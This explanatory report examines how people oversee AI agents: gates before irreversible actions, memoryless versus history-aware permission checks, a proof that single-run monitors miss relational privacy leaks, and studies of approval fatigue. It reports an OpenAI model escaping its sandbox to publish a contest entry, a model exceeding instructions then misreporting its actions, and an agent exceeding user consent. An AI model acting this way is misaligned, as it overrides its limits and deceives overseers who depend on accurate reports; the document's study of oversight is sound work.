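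People also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the use of OpenAI's Codex. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, one employee's agents recently worked about 71 hours in an average day, with several running in parallel. If that employee worked eight hours, the agents worked almost nine hours for every hour the employee was there.

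Nearly 29% of OpenAI's employees had at least five agents working at once at some point during one week in June. These employees are unusual, since they know the technology well and have no usage limits. Roughly two thirds of users outside the company never had even two agents working at once. But outside users are also delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, about a quarter of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

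Nobody can read 71 hours of activity in a day, let alone approve each step. To supervise the run, the heaviest users must rely on software to choose what they look at.

### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic's February study is the main evidence that people move toward this kind of supervision on their own. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

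Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by monitoring its work and stepping in when something needs correcting, rather than by approving each action. The company therefore advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, and wants policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers can use it with fewer approval prompts, though that doesn't make the inference wrong.

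The behavior would look much the same if experienced users ran into more errors. They may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. They may also let it do more in each turn, which leaves more room for errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical novice prompt led to about five actions and a typical expert prompt led to about twelve.

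That difference alone could account for the rise in interruptions. Suppose a user is equally likely to interrupt at each action. If a turn of five actions has a 5% chance of being interrupted, the chance per action is about 1%, and a turn of twelve actions would have about a 12% chance. This is more than the 9% Anthropic observed, even though the user is no more watchful than before. The calculation is only illustrative, because the expertise study rated how well people knew the task at hand, not how many sessions they had completed.

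The reasons people gave for stepping in, as classified by Claude from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, also point mostly to ordinary problems with the work. The table compares the most common ones with the reasons Claude Code stopped by itself:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
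| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

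"Doing too much" may include some cases where the agent exceeded its permission. But the common reasons don't clearly include the user seeing the agent head for a forbidden outcome.

Anthropic's internal figures also fit the explanation based on errors. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because less was going wrong, although growing trust could have had the same effect.

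In the independent data, most correction seems to happen after a turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure in their next message. A correction at that point is soon enough if the user can still undo the work, but too late if the agent has already sent an email.

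Experienced users do step in sometimes, but the interruption rate can't show whether they were watching during the other 91% of turns. To find out, researchers would need to know how many turns were going wrong and what share of those the users stopped.

The approval figures also date from before auto mode became the default, so a new user who sees few prompts today may not have decided to trust the agent.

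### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also bring a person into the run by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Many summaries misstate this result. For example, the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* by ai-agent-economy says the agent stops twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic did find that the agent asked questions more often than people interrupted it on complex tasks, but the "twice" figure compares how often it asked on complex and simple tasks.

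The misreading makes the agent seem more reliable than its user at stopping a run. Anthropic itself cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, even though they worked for longer periods.

Questions help most when the agent recognizes that it is unsure. OpenAI's model had an obvious question to ask before publishing its speedrun result, because its instructions conflicted and a sandbox blocked it. It spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox instead of asking. So an overseer can't assume that a run is going well just because the agent hasn't asked any questions.

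### When the stop comes too late

The main objection to supervising the run is that the overseer may recognize a problem only after the damage is done. After the GitHub posting, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the contest arguably benefited. But if the model had published a password or customers' phone numbers, closing the page would not have made them private again.

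Supervision works best when trouble develops gradually, as when an agent spends two hours on the wrong problem or accumulates data it doesn't need. It works badly when one quick action, such as sending an email, does all the damage, because a person has to be "in a position to intervene", in Anthropic's phrase, before the agent acts.

Supporters can combine supervision of the whole run with gates, which are mandatory stops before actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would contain about four irreversible ones, so a person would make about four decisions instead of 500.

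That estimate needs some caution, because Claude classified the calls and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that answers customers' emails would reach a gate far more often. Anthropic also couldn't link its customers' calls into whole runs, so it had to judge each call separately. The 0.8% leaves out outcomes that become irreversible through several reversible steps, such as when an agent puts a file in a shared folder and someone later copies it.

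The same study found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. So the tasks with the most ways to go wrong may get the least supervision, which strengthens the case for gates that don't depend on someone choosing to watch.

A gate also gives the overseer a deadline for reaching a conclusion. In the office task, the software would hold the email to Dana while a monitor read the earlier steps. If the monitor found that the report contained phone numbers from the search, the manager could see this before deciding.

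*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an arrangement of this kind in a simulated back office, with a model as the overseer. Before every irreversible action, the overseer receives the agent's task, instructions and tools, along with everything the agent has done so far. It can let the agent proceed or replace the pending action with a different one, after which the agent continues alone. The overseer may intervene only once in a run, and it loses credit if it disrupts work that would have succeeded or lets a mistake through.

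These rules make it clear why timing is difficult. If the overseer uses its one intervention on a small problem at step 20, it has none left for a serious one at step 60. A real manager could intervene repeatedly and ask the agent questions, but would have limited patience and could do damage by stopping good work.

Gates don't fully answer the objection, because an agent may reach the same result by a route that has no gate. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to prevent publication, but the model found a way around it. During that hour, anyone reading the trajectory could have seen what the model was trying to do. A monitor that paused the session while the model was looking for a way out would have prevented the posting.

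### When the agent's own account is wrong

The credential incident was easy to recognize from the record because OpenAI's model wrote out what it was doing, but overseers can't count on a model to do that. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned an October release, and its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

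IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in tests, a new OpenAI model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. This combination is especially bad for anyone supervising a long run. People with dozens of hours of activity to cover will rely on the agent's progress reports, and those reports could describe ordinary work while the agent was exceeding its instructions.

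A monitor therefore needs to read the actions and their results, and check the agent's account against them. In the office task, the agent might truthfully report that it had sent Dana a summary of last quarter's departures, without mentioning the phone numbers.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitors can find important choices of this kind that a long-running agent did not bring to its user's attention. The monitor also has to point to the supporting evidence in the record, so the manager can check the file without having to trust the agent's summary or the monitor's.

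## Whether permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

Critics of per-action approval argue that an agent can reach a forbidden result through individually permitted steps. A short proof shows that they are right about checks that consider only the current action. Giving the check access to the run's history solves the problem for many rules, but for one kind of rule, no amount of history from a single run is enough.

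### A check with no memory

Suppose a check receives one proposed action at a time, with its details, and returns "allow" or "refuse". It keeps no record of earlier actions, so it always returns the same result for the same request. Let S be the set of actions it allows.

This check allows every sequence of actions from S, in any order and with any number of repeats. It allows the first action because that action is in S. If it has allowed the first n actions and the next one is also in S, it allows that one too, because its decision doesn't depend on the first n. By induction, it allows sequences of every length.

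If the actions a₁, …, aₙ are all in S but together produce a forbidden result, the check can prevent that result only if at least one of them is removed from S. The agent then can't take that action even when it would be harmless. The office agent's access to both customer records and email was an example of this.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, calls such rules "memoryless". He proved that a check can enforce strictly more rules if it keeps even an unordered list of past actions. One of his examples is the Chinese Wall policy, which stops a consultant who has seen one company's confidential files from opening a competitor's. The consultant may start with either company, so a memoryless check must either permit both or block one permanently. A check that remembers which files the consultant has opened can allow either company's files first and then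 refuse the other's.

Fong also proved that an unordered list is not enough to enforce some rules. For example, if a report may be sent only when someone has reviewed it since the last edit, the check needs a record of whether the edit or the review came last.

### Twelve refunds

AWS gives a sample rule that lets a customer service agent process a refund when the amount is below $500. The rule contains no limit on how many such refunds the agent may make. Suppose a shop is more careful and sets two limits, $50 for any one refund and $500 in total for any one customer. A customer keeps complaining, and the agent keeps paying $45:

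| Refund | Total if the agent pays it | Check on the single refund | Check that remembers the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $45 | Allow | Allow |
| 2nd | $90 | Allow | Allow |
| 11th | $495 | Allow | Allow |
| 12th | $540 | Allow | Refuse |

The twelfth request is identical to the first, so a memoryless check can't allow one and refuse the other. Lowering the limit on single refunds doesn't solve this. If the check allows a refund of r dollars and the agent can repeat the request, ⌊500/r⌋ + 1 refunds will exceed $500. That takes 12 refunds at $45 each, or 501 at $1 each. A memoryless check can enforce the total only by refusing this customer every refund.

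A check that adds up the refunds stops the run exactly at the twelfth, and it would still allow a final refund of $5. The check doesn't have to store the total itself if it can look up the amount in the customer's account each time.

If an agent sends all twelve requests at once and the check counts only completed refunds, the total is zero each time and every request is allowed. InfoQ (2026) describes the same problem with three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 and a limit of $5,000. Counting requests instead of completed transfers fixes it, because the third request brings the total to $6,000.

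A failed attempt then uses up part of the allowance, a drawback that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) accept in *Agenra*. Their system lets an agent send a report to a colleague once, and it marks that permission as used before the mail tool runs. If the tool reports a failure, the system refuses a retry, since the first message may have gone out anyway.

The check also needs a history that goes back far enough. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can count actions or keep a running total, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The application that calls the service chooses the session's identifier, and each new session starts a new count, so the agent could pay the same customer $495 in each of several sessions. Changing the temporal rules also resets the count, because AWS ends the open sessions and new ones start with an empty history. A per-customer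 limit should use a total stored in the customer's account.

Rules with memory can interact in unexpected ways too. In an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The software checks the permissions in order, starting with the one for B, and uses up the first that fits. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and is left with one that covers only A. It can no longer delete B, which it was supposed to do, but it can delete A a second time, which nobody intended.

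### When the history is enough

The twelfth refund is the first moment at which the run breaks the rule. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider used this idea to work out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such a rule must meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
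- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a *safety property*. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file, which is similar to the path rule about restricted records and external email.

For these rules, approving actions one at a time can work. Suppose the run a₁, …, aₙ breaks the rule, and let k be the smallest number for which a₁, …, aₖ breaks it. Then the run still complied with the rule after step k − 1, and refusing aₖ keeps it compliant. A reviewer who knows the first k − 1 steps and the details of aₖ has enough information to make that decision, although they may still get it wrong.

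For single-run properties, critics and defenders of per-action approval disagree mainly about what the reviewer sees. Pandey and colleagues prove that most concerns in their global policy are single-run properties. These include whether an action stays within the user's task, whether its data came from an acceptable source, whether the user consented to a disclosure, and whether delegated authority is still valid.

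They also examined how much each extra piece of information helps. Their program, AL-Synth, takes a small model of an agent and searches for the shortest run that passes every available check and still breaks the policy. They repeated the search for eight kinds of violation and nine levels of information, and an exhaustive search confirmed all 72 results. Each row of the table keeps the information from the rows above it:

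| Information added | Violation it exposes | Kinds still missed |
|---|---|---|
| The current action alone | None | 8 |
| What the user intended | An action outside the task | 7 |
| Labels on data and its permitted purpose | Labeled data used for the wrong purpose | 6 |
| Where the data came from | A result based on a forbidden source | 5 |
| What the user consented to | A single disclosure without consent | 4 |
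| Who delegated authority, and whether it is still valid | Use of authority that nobody rechecked | 3 |
| Running totals | Disclosures that exceed consent only when added up | 2 |
| How data moved between systems | Labeled data that reaches a forbidden output | 1 |
| A second run to compare | A disclosure that depends on a private reason | 0 |

The order and number of the middle rows depend on how Pandey and colleagues chose to divide violations. The second-to-last row also comes with some false alarms. But every row except the last concerns information that a system could record from one run and show a reviewer.

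A test with a live agent shows what the running total adds. Pandey and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure overall. The agent ran the task 60 times under each of three arrangements:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| A check of each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
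| A check that counted disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Each disclosure served the purpose and only their total was too large, so the purpose check had no basis for blocking any of them. The counting check also blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

The zero in the last row is unsurprising, because the guard blocked any action that would take the agent past the limit that defined a failure. Pandey and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the guard worked as designed. The more useful finding is that an agent with no hostile instructions exceeded its user's consent in more than a third of runs. The rate varies by model, and a second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded consent under any of the three arrangements.

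### Refusing the last step does not undo the others

When a check blocks the twelfth refund, the customer keeps the $495 from the first eleven, which is acceptable here because the shop was willing to pay up to $500. Other combinations of steps cause more problems if they are stopped partway.

Suppose an agent has to move a traveler to a later flight and may spend up to $300. It cancels the old ticket, which it has permission to do, and then finds that the cheapest new one costs $340. The spending check correctly blocks the purchase, leaving the traveler without a ticket. Schneider describes a similar case in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the service is delivered, but the seller can comply by doing nothing and keeping the money.

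The last chance to prevent the harm by refusing a step may therefore come before the run breaks any rule. In the travel case, that chance came at the cancellation. To judge that step, a reviewer would have needed to know what was coming next, which is a reason to show the plan along with the history. The developer could also change the order so that the agent reserves the new seat before it gives up the old one.

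Schneider's "no bad moment yet" test also fails for some duties. A rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the service has no first moment of violation, since the seller could always still deliver. Adding a deadline creates such a moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's monitor would be able to observe a price rising, a deadline passing, or a colleague opening a shared file, but couldn't prevent any of these by refusing the agent's actions.

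### When neither run looks wrong

Some rules fail Schneider's first condition because they can't be checked against a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose average response time over all its runs must stay below one second. One run with a three-second delay doesn't show that the service has broken this rule, because faster runs may bring the average down.

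The other main example is *noninterference*, a rule about secrets. It requires that the actions of people with high security clearance make no difference to what people with low clearance can observe. Whether those actions made a difference depends on what would have happened without them, which is a question about another run.

Pandey and colleagues apply this idea to a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to "find a time for a team meeting next week" and lets it share which slots are free and which are busy. The assistant can also read why a slot is busy, but it doesn't have permission to let the reasons affect what it tells other people. Consider two possible runs:

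| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free slots | 10 and 11, among others | The same |
| Reason for one busy slot | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Each run looks fine because the assistant read the calendar, picked a free slot and offered it. But if the private reason changed the offer, the offer carries information about the interview, and a colleague who learned the pattern could guess when the user had an interview.

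The same difficulty would arise in a more serious case, such as a shop's agent offering smaller refunds to customers whose records mention an illness. A $20 offer would look normal on its own, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing it with the $40 that an otherwise identical customer received.

Pandey and colleagues define the rule for a set S of runs that the agent can produce. In words, if two runs have the same request and the same authorized information, they must disclose the same things. In symbols, for all runs t and t′ in S,

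if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't sensitive, and hi(t) is the sensitive material the agent can read. D picks out the part of that material that the purpose authorizes, here whether each slot is free or busy. The agent's disclosures are obs(t), and α keeps only the features that matter to the policy, such as the slot offered and the recipient. Runs A and B agree on low and D but differ on α, so any set of runs that contains both breaks the rule.

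This is a relational property, which means that checking it requires comparing one run with another. Joining several sessions into one long history would solve the refund total problem but is usually not enough here. The assistant handled one week with one calendar. Its run has to be compared with one in which the interview was an ordinary meeting, and that second run may never have happened.

### The proof and an objection to it

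The central theorem of Pandey and colleagues is that a monitor of single runs which never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this rule. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any run t and apply the rule to the set that contains only t. The only comparison available is between t and itself, and a run always discloses the same things as itself. So every run complies when considered alone.
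2. A monitor of single runs raises a false alarm if it flags a run that complies alone. To avoid all false alarms, it must flag no run that complies alone.
3. By step 1, that means it must flag no run at all. It therefore detects nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a more intelligent model or a more detailed log wouldn't change the conclusion.

One can object that the theorem's result depends mostly on how it defines a false alarm. If the assistant wrote in its notes, "Offering 11 because of the interview," most people would say that an alarm at this point was justified. Under the theorem, the alarm would count as false because the run still complies when considered on its own.

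A further result in the same paper, about what a single run can reveal, partly answers this objection. Suppose one assistant chooses at random among the free slots, and another offers slot 11 whenever there is an interview. Either could offer slot 11 this week. A monitor given the request, the free slots and the offer has the same evidence in both cases, so any verdict it gives will be wrong for one of the assistants. Telling the monitor about the interview wouldn't be enough to distinguish them, since the random assistant sometimes offers slot 11 in interview weeks too.

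This second argument leaves out the agent's written reasoning, which could reveal a violation, as it did when OpenAI's long-running model openly described getting around a security check. A monitor that reads the reasoning may well catch some relational violations in practice, but it can't rule out others, because an agent may not write down what influenced its choice.

The random assistant can break the rule as written without revealing anything, because it may offer different slots in two identical weeks. For agents with some randomness, which include most language models in use, Pandey and colleagues instead recommend that the probability of each offer, given the request and the free slots, be the same whatever the private reason is.

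Checking probabilities takes many runs. Suppose an assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of ordinary weeks and 60% of interview weeks. To meet the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an auditor would need nearly 400 runs for each kind of week. Smaller differences take more runs to detect, and no finite number of runs can rule out every leak.

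### Three ways out, and a fourth

According to Pandey and colleagues, anyone who wants to detect these violations has exactly three options:

- *Accept false alarms.* The monitor could block every proposal once the assistant has read a private reason. This prevents the leak, but it also stops an assistant that would have behaved properly. Schneider made the same observation about older security software, which controls the flow of information by enforcing a rule stricter than the one people actually want.
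- *Audit the agent offline.* A tester prepares pairs of calendars that differ only in the private reason, runs the assistant on both many times, and compares the offers. This can show that an assistant tends to leak, but it doesn't stop a particular message from going out.
- *Compare runs during use.* Before releasing an offer, the software could run the assistant again on a copy of the calendar with the reason changed, and hold the offer if the two differ. This at least doubles the computing cost, and the second run must not send any real messages. With a random assistant, one extra run would also produce false alarms.

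A company can also prevent the violation instead of trying to detect it. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the private reason can't influence the offer. But the assistant then can't use the reasons for anything else, such as suggesting that the user move a routine meeting. For a scheduling assistant this is probably the best of the four, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a violation. It is less attractive when the agent needs the sensitive material for another part of the same task. The refund agent might have to read about an illness to answer a question about a product, and the company would then need a separate step, without access to that information, to set the refund amount.

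### What the experiments add

Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as reviewers on the calendar case, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each three times, for 30 trials per model. The models judged the actions one by one in one arrangement and saw both runs together in the other.

| What the reviewer judged | Result in 30 trials per model |
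|---|---|
| Single actions from the two calendar runs | Eight models never blocked anything; Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in 3 |
| Single actions from harmless runs | Seven models never blocked anything; DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 2 and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
| An email that plainly went outside the task | All nine models blocked it in all 30 |
| Both calendar runs together | Eight models caught the violation in all 30; Llama-4-Maverick did in 17 |

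Kimi-K2.6 blocked the problem runs about as rarely as the harmless ones, so its three blocks look like general caution. The models' responses to the plainly wrong email show that they were not approving everything.

The zeros in the first row are little evidence of the models' ability, because no reviewer could have found the violation from the information the models were given. They illustrate the theorem, which doesn't depend on experimental support. The last row is more informative because it shows that most current models can recognize the problem once they have both runs. Having the information doesn't guarantee success, though, since Llama-4-Maverick missed the violation in 13 trials.

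The experiment does not show how useful such a comparison would be in practice. Pandey and colleagues report false alarms for the models that judged single actions, but do not report them for the models that compared two runs. Two runs can differ just because the assistant broke a tie at random, so a reviewer that flagged every difference would score perfectly on this test but raise enough false alarms to be a nuisance in real use.

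Their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran into this problem. They tested whether the model's offers depended on a private reason, and their first analysis showed a clear, stable signal. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. The software had been counting a word that appeared more often in one condition. After correcting this, they found no violation in 80 scheduling trials. The model also resisted planted instructions in all ten tests, and stayed within a narrow consent limit in another ten. Ten clean trials are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

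A proof shows that monitors of single runs can't reliably catch relational violations, but there is very little evidence that capable agents commit them. The tasks were synthetic and the agent models were small. Pandey and colleagues propose measuring realistic work with many tools next. Until someone does that, the forbidden totals and combinations that a check with memory can catch seem more pressing, because a live agent did exceed its user's consent in that way.

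### Does a human approver see only the current action?

Pandey and colleagues also rated six existing safeguards by the information each one uses. They worked from published designs and did not run the software, so a bug might make a real system do worse than its rating. The two strongest, Fides and SafeFlow, covered seven of the eight kinds of violation. All six missed the relational kind because none of them compared runs.

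Approval by a person got the lowest rating. It covered none of the eight, because the rating assumes that the person gets only the "current action, shown to a human". This is a harsh rating, although Pandey and colleagues call their ratings deliberately charitable.

Some real approval screens fit the description, including the sample program in OpenAI's kit. But even then, the person usually knows what they asked for. A manager who sees a request to email the report to a stranger will recognize it as outside the task, which is the first kind of violation on the list. The software-based reviewers in the experiment recognized a similar email every time.

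A better approval screen would raise the rating further. Kaptein and colleagues treat "what context to surface to the reviewer" as part of designing the approval, along with when to ask and what a "yes" permits afterward. If the screen showed the original instruction, the sources of the data and a running total of disclosures, the reviewer would have most of the information behind the rating of seven for Fides and SafeFlow. The refund agent's supervisor, for instance, would need only one extra line saying that the customer has already received $495.

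A person approving each step still couldn't catch the relational kind, because the theorem applies to people as well as software. The calendar's owner knows about the interview and can see that the assistant offered slot 11 when slot 10 was also free, but can't tell from one proposal whether the interview affected that choice. Someone who approved these proposals every week might eventually notice a pattern, but only by comparing runs from memory.

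## Whether people notice the step they should refuse

Even if an approval screen shows everything the manager needs to know about the email to Dana, the manager may click "approve" without reading it. Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability.

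### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it also published an experiment on how often people miss a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

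Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared these decisions with how auto mode's automated reviewer handled the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction:

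| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column of figures shows how much a person would add as a backup to an automated reviewer. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught about 5% of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943.

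Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce such a decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts than those who read carefully. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts in their everyday work, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

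Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a business decision. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused. A reviewer could score 89% by blocking nearly everything, but this is unlikely to explain auto mode's result because it has a low rate of false alarms on real work.

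Willison accepted that constant confirmation makes people careless, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported in March. The gap in the experiment was 75 percentage points, so these objections cast more doubt on the size of auto mode's advantage than on whether it has one.

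The main limitation is that the planted command was obviously dangerous. The experiment therefore measured whether people read and understand a single prompt, but it did not test whether people or auto mode detect a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. Paying more attention would help people catch the planted command, but the manager would also need more information to refuse the email to Dana.

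### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

You can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by approval rate alone. Suppose one reviewer receives 100 requests, three of them harmful, and refuses exactly those three. Another receives 100 requests, ten of them harmful, and refuses one harmful request and two harmless ones. Both have approved 97%. OpenAI's Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, approved an even larger share in the company's snapshot.

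*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends looking at how long reviews take. People's attention may be fading if they spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. These are better warning signs than the approval rate, though reviewers may also get faster by learning to recognize routine commands.

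Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the same people who approve requests with little thought do stop to consider plans, but plans also contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, while a request to run a routine test gives them little to object to. The higher rejection rate also doesn't show that users reject the right plans. When He and colleagues planted flaws in plans, people trusted the flawed ones about as often as the sound ones.

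### Users who stop the prompts

Many users have arranged not to see some of the prompts. Claude Code runs most commands through Bash, which can do nearly anything on a computer that its user can. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some Bash commands, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear from the report whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

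Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where an agent can do little harm. But the figures mean that agents under "manual approval" often take many actions that nobody approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* found a similar pattern among software practitioners. Only 30.8% of its survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, and the interviews suggest that people supervise less closely as they grow more confident in an agent.

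*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, an agent might ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts can also encourage automatic approval, since people have little reason to keep reading prompts that don't show what will happen.

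### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

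Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

This supports the experiment with evidence from people's own work, but there are several problems with the comparison:

- *Only flagged sessions count.* The percentages are not rates of harm across all use. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged harm would amount to 63 cases per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. If they flagged auto mode less often, its real advantage would be larger than it appears.
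- *Users chose their own mode.* Anthropic had initially recommended auto mode only for isolated environments. Users who followed that advice would have kept their work on live databases in manual sessions, where mistakes do more damage.
- *A model did the grading.* Deciding whether a user had asked for something is the judgment that auto mode's reviewer most often got wrong in March. If the grader made the same mistake, it would have excused some of the harm that auto mode let through.
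- *The accounts had opted in.* Anthropic used only accounts whose owners allowed it to analyze their data, and their work may differ from other people's.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode did not make things dramatically worse, but it can't show that switching a given user from manual approval to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

### Four versions of the approval screen

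In the most useful experiment on harmful sequences, Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, assigning 20 of their 80 volunteers to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Two thirds of the violations were cumulative, meaning that volunteers could recognize them only by considering earlier steps.

| Screen | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
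|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen combined the same facts into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Volunteers who saw this screen made fewer mistakes than those who saw the time-ordered history, but the difference could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

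Volunteers who saw the full record in time order still approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations, and those who had the consequence spelled out approved 22 of 80. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved seven of 30. A fuller screen would therefore give the manager a better chance of noticing the phone numbers in report.pdf, but the manager could easily still miss them.

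The consequence screen works better but takes longer. At the median speeds, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. That slower pace is practical for a few important actions a day, but few people would accept it for every command.

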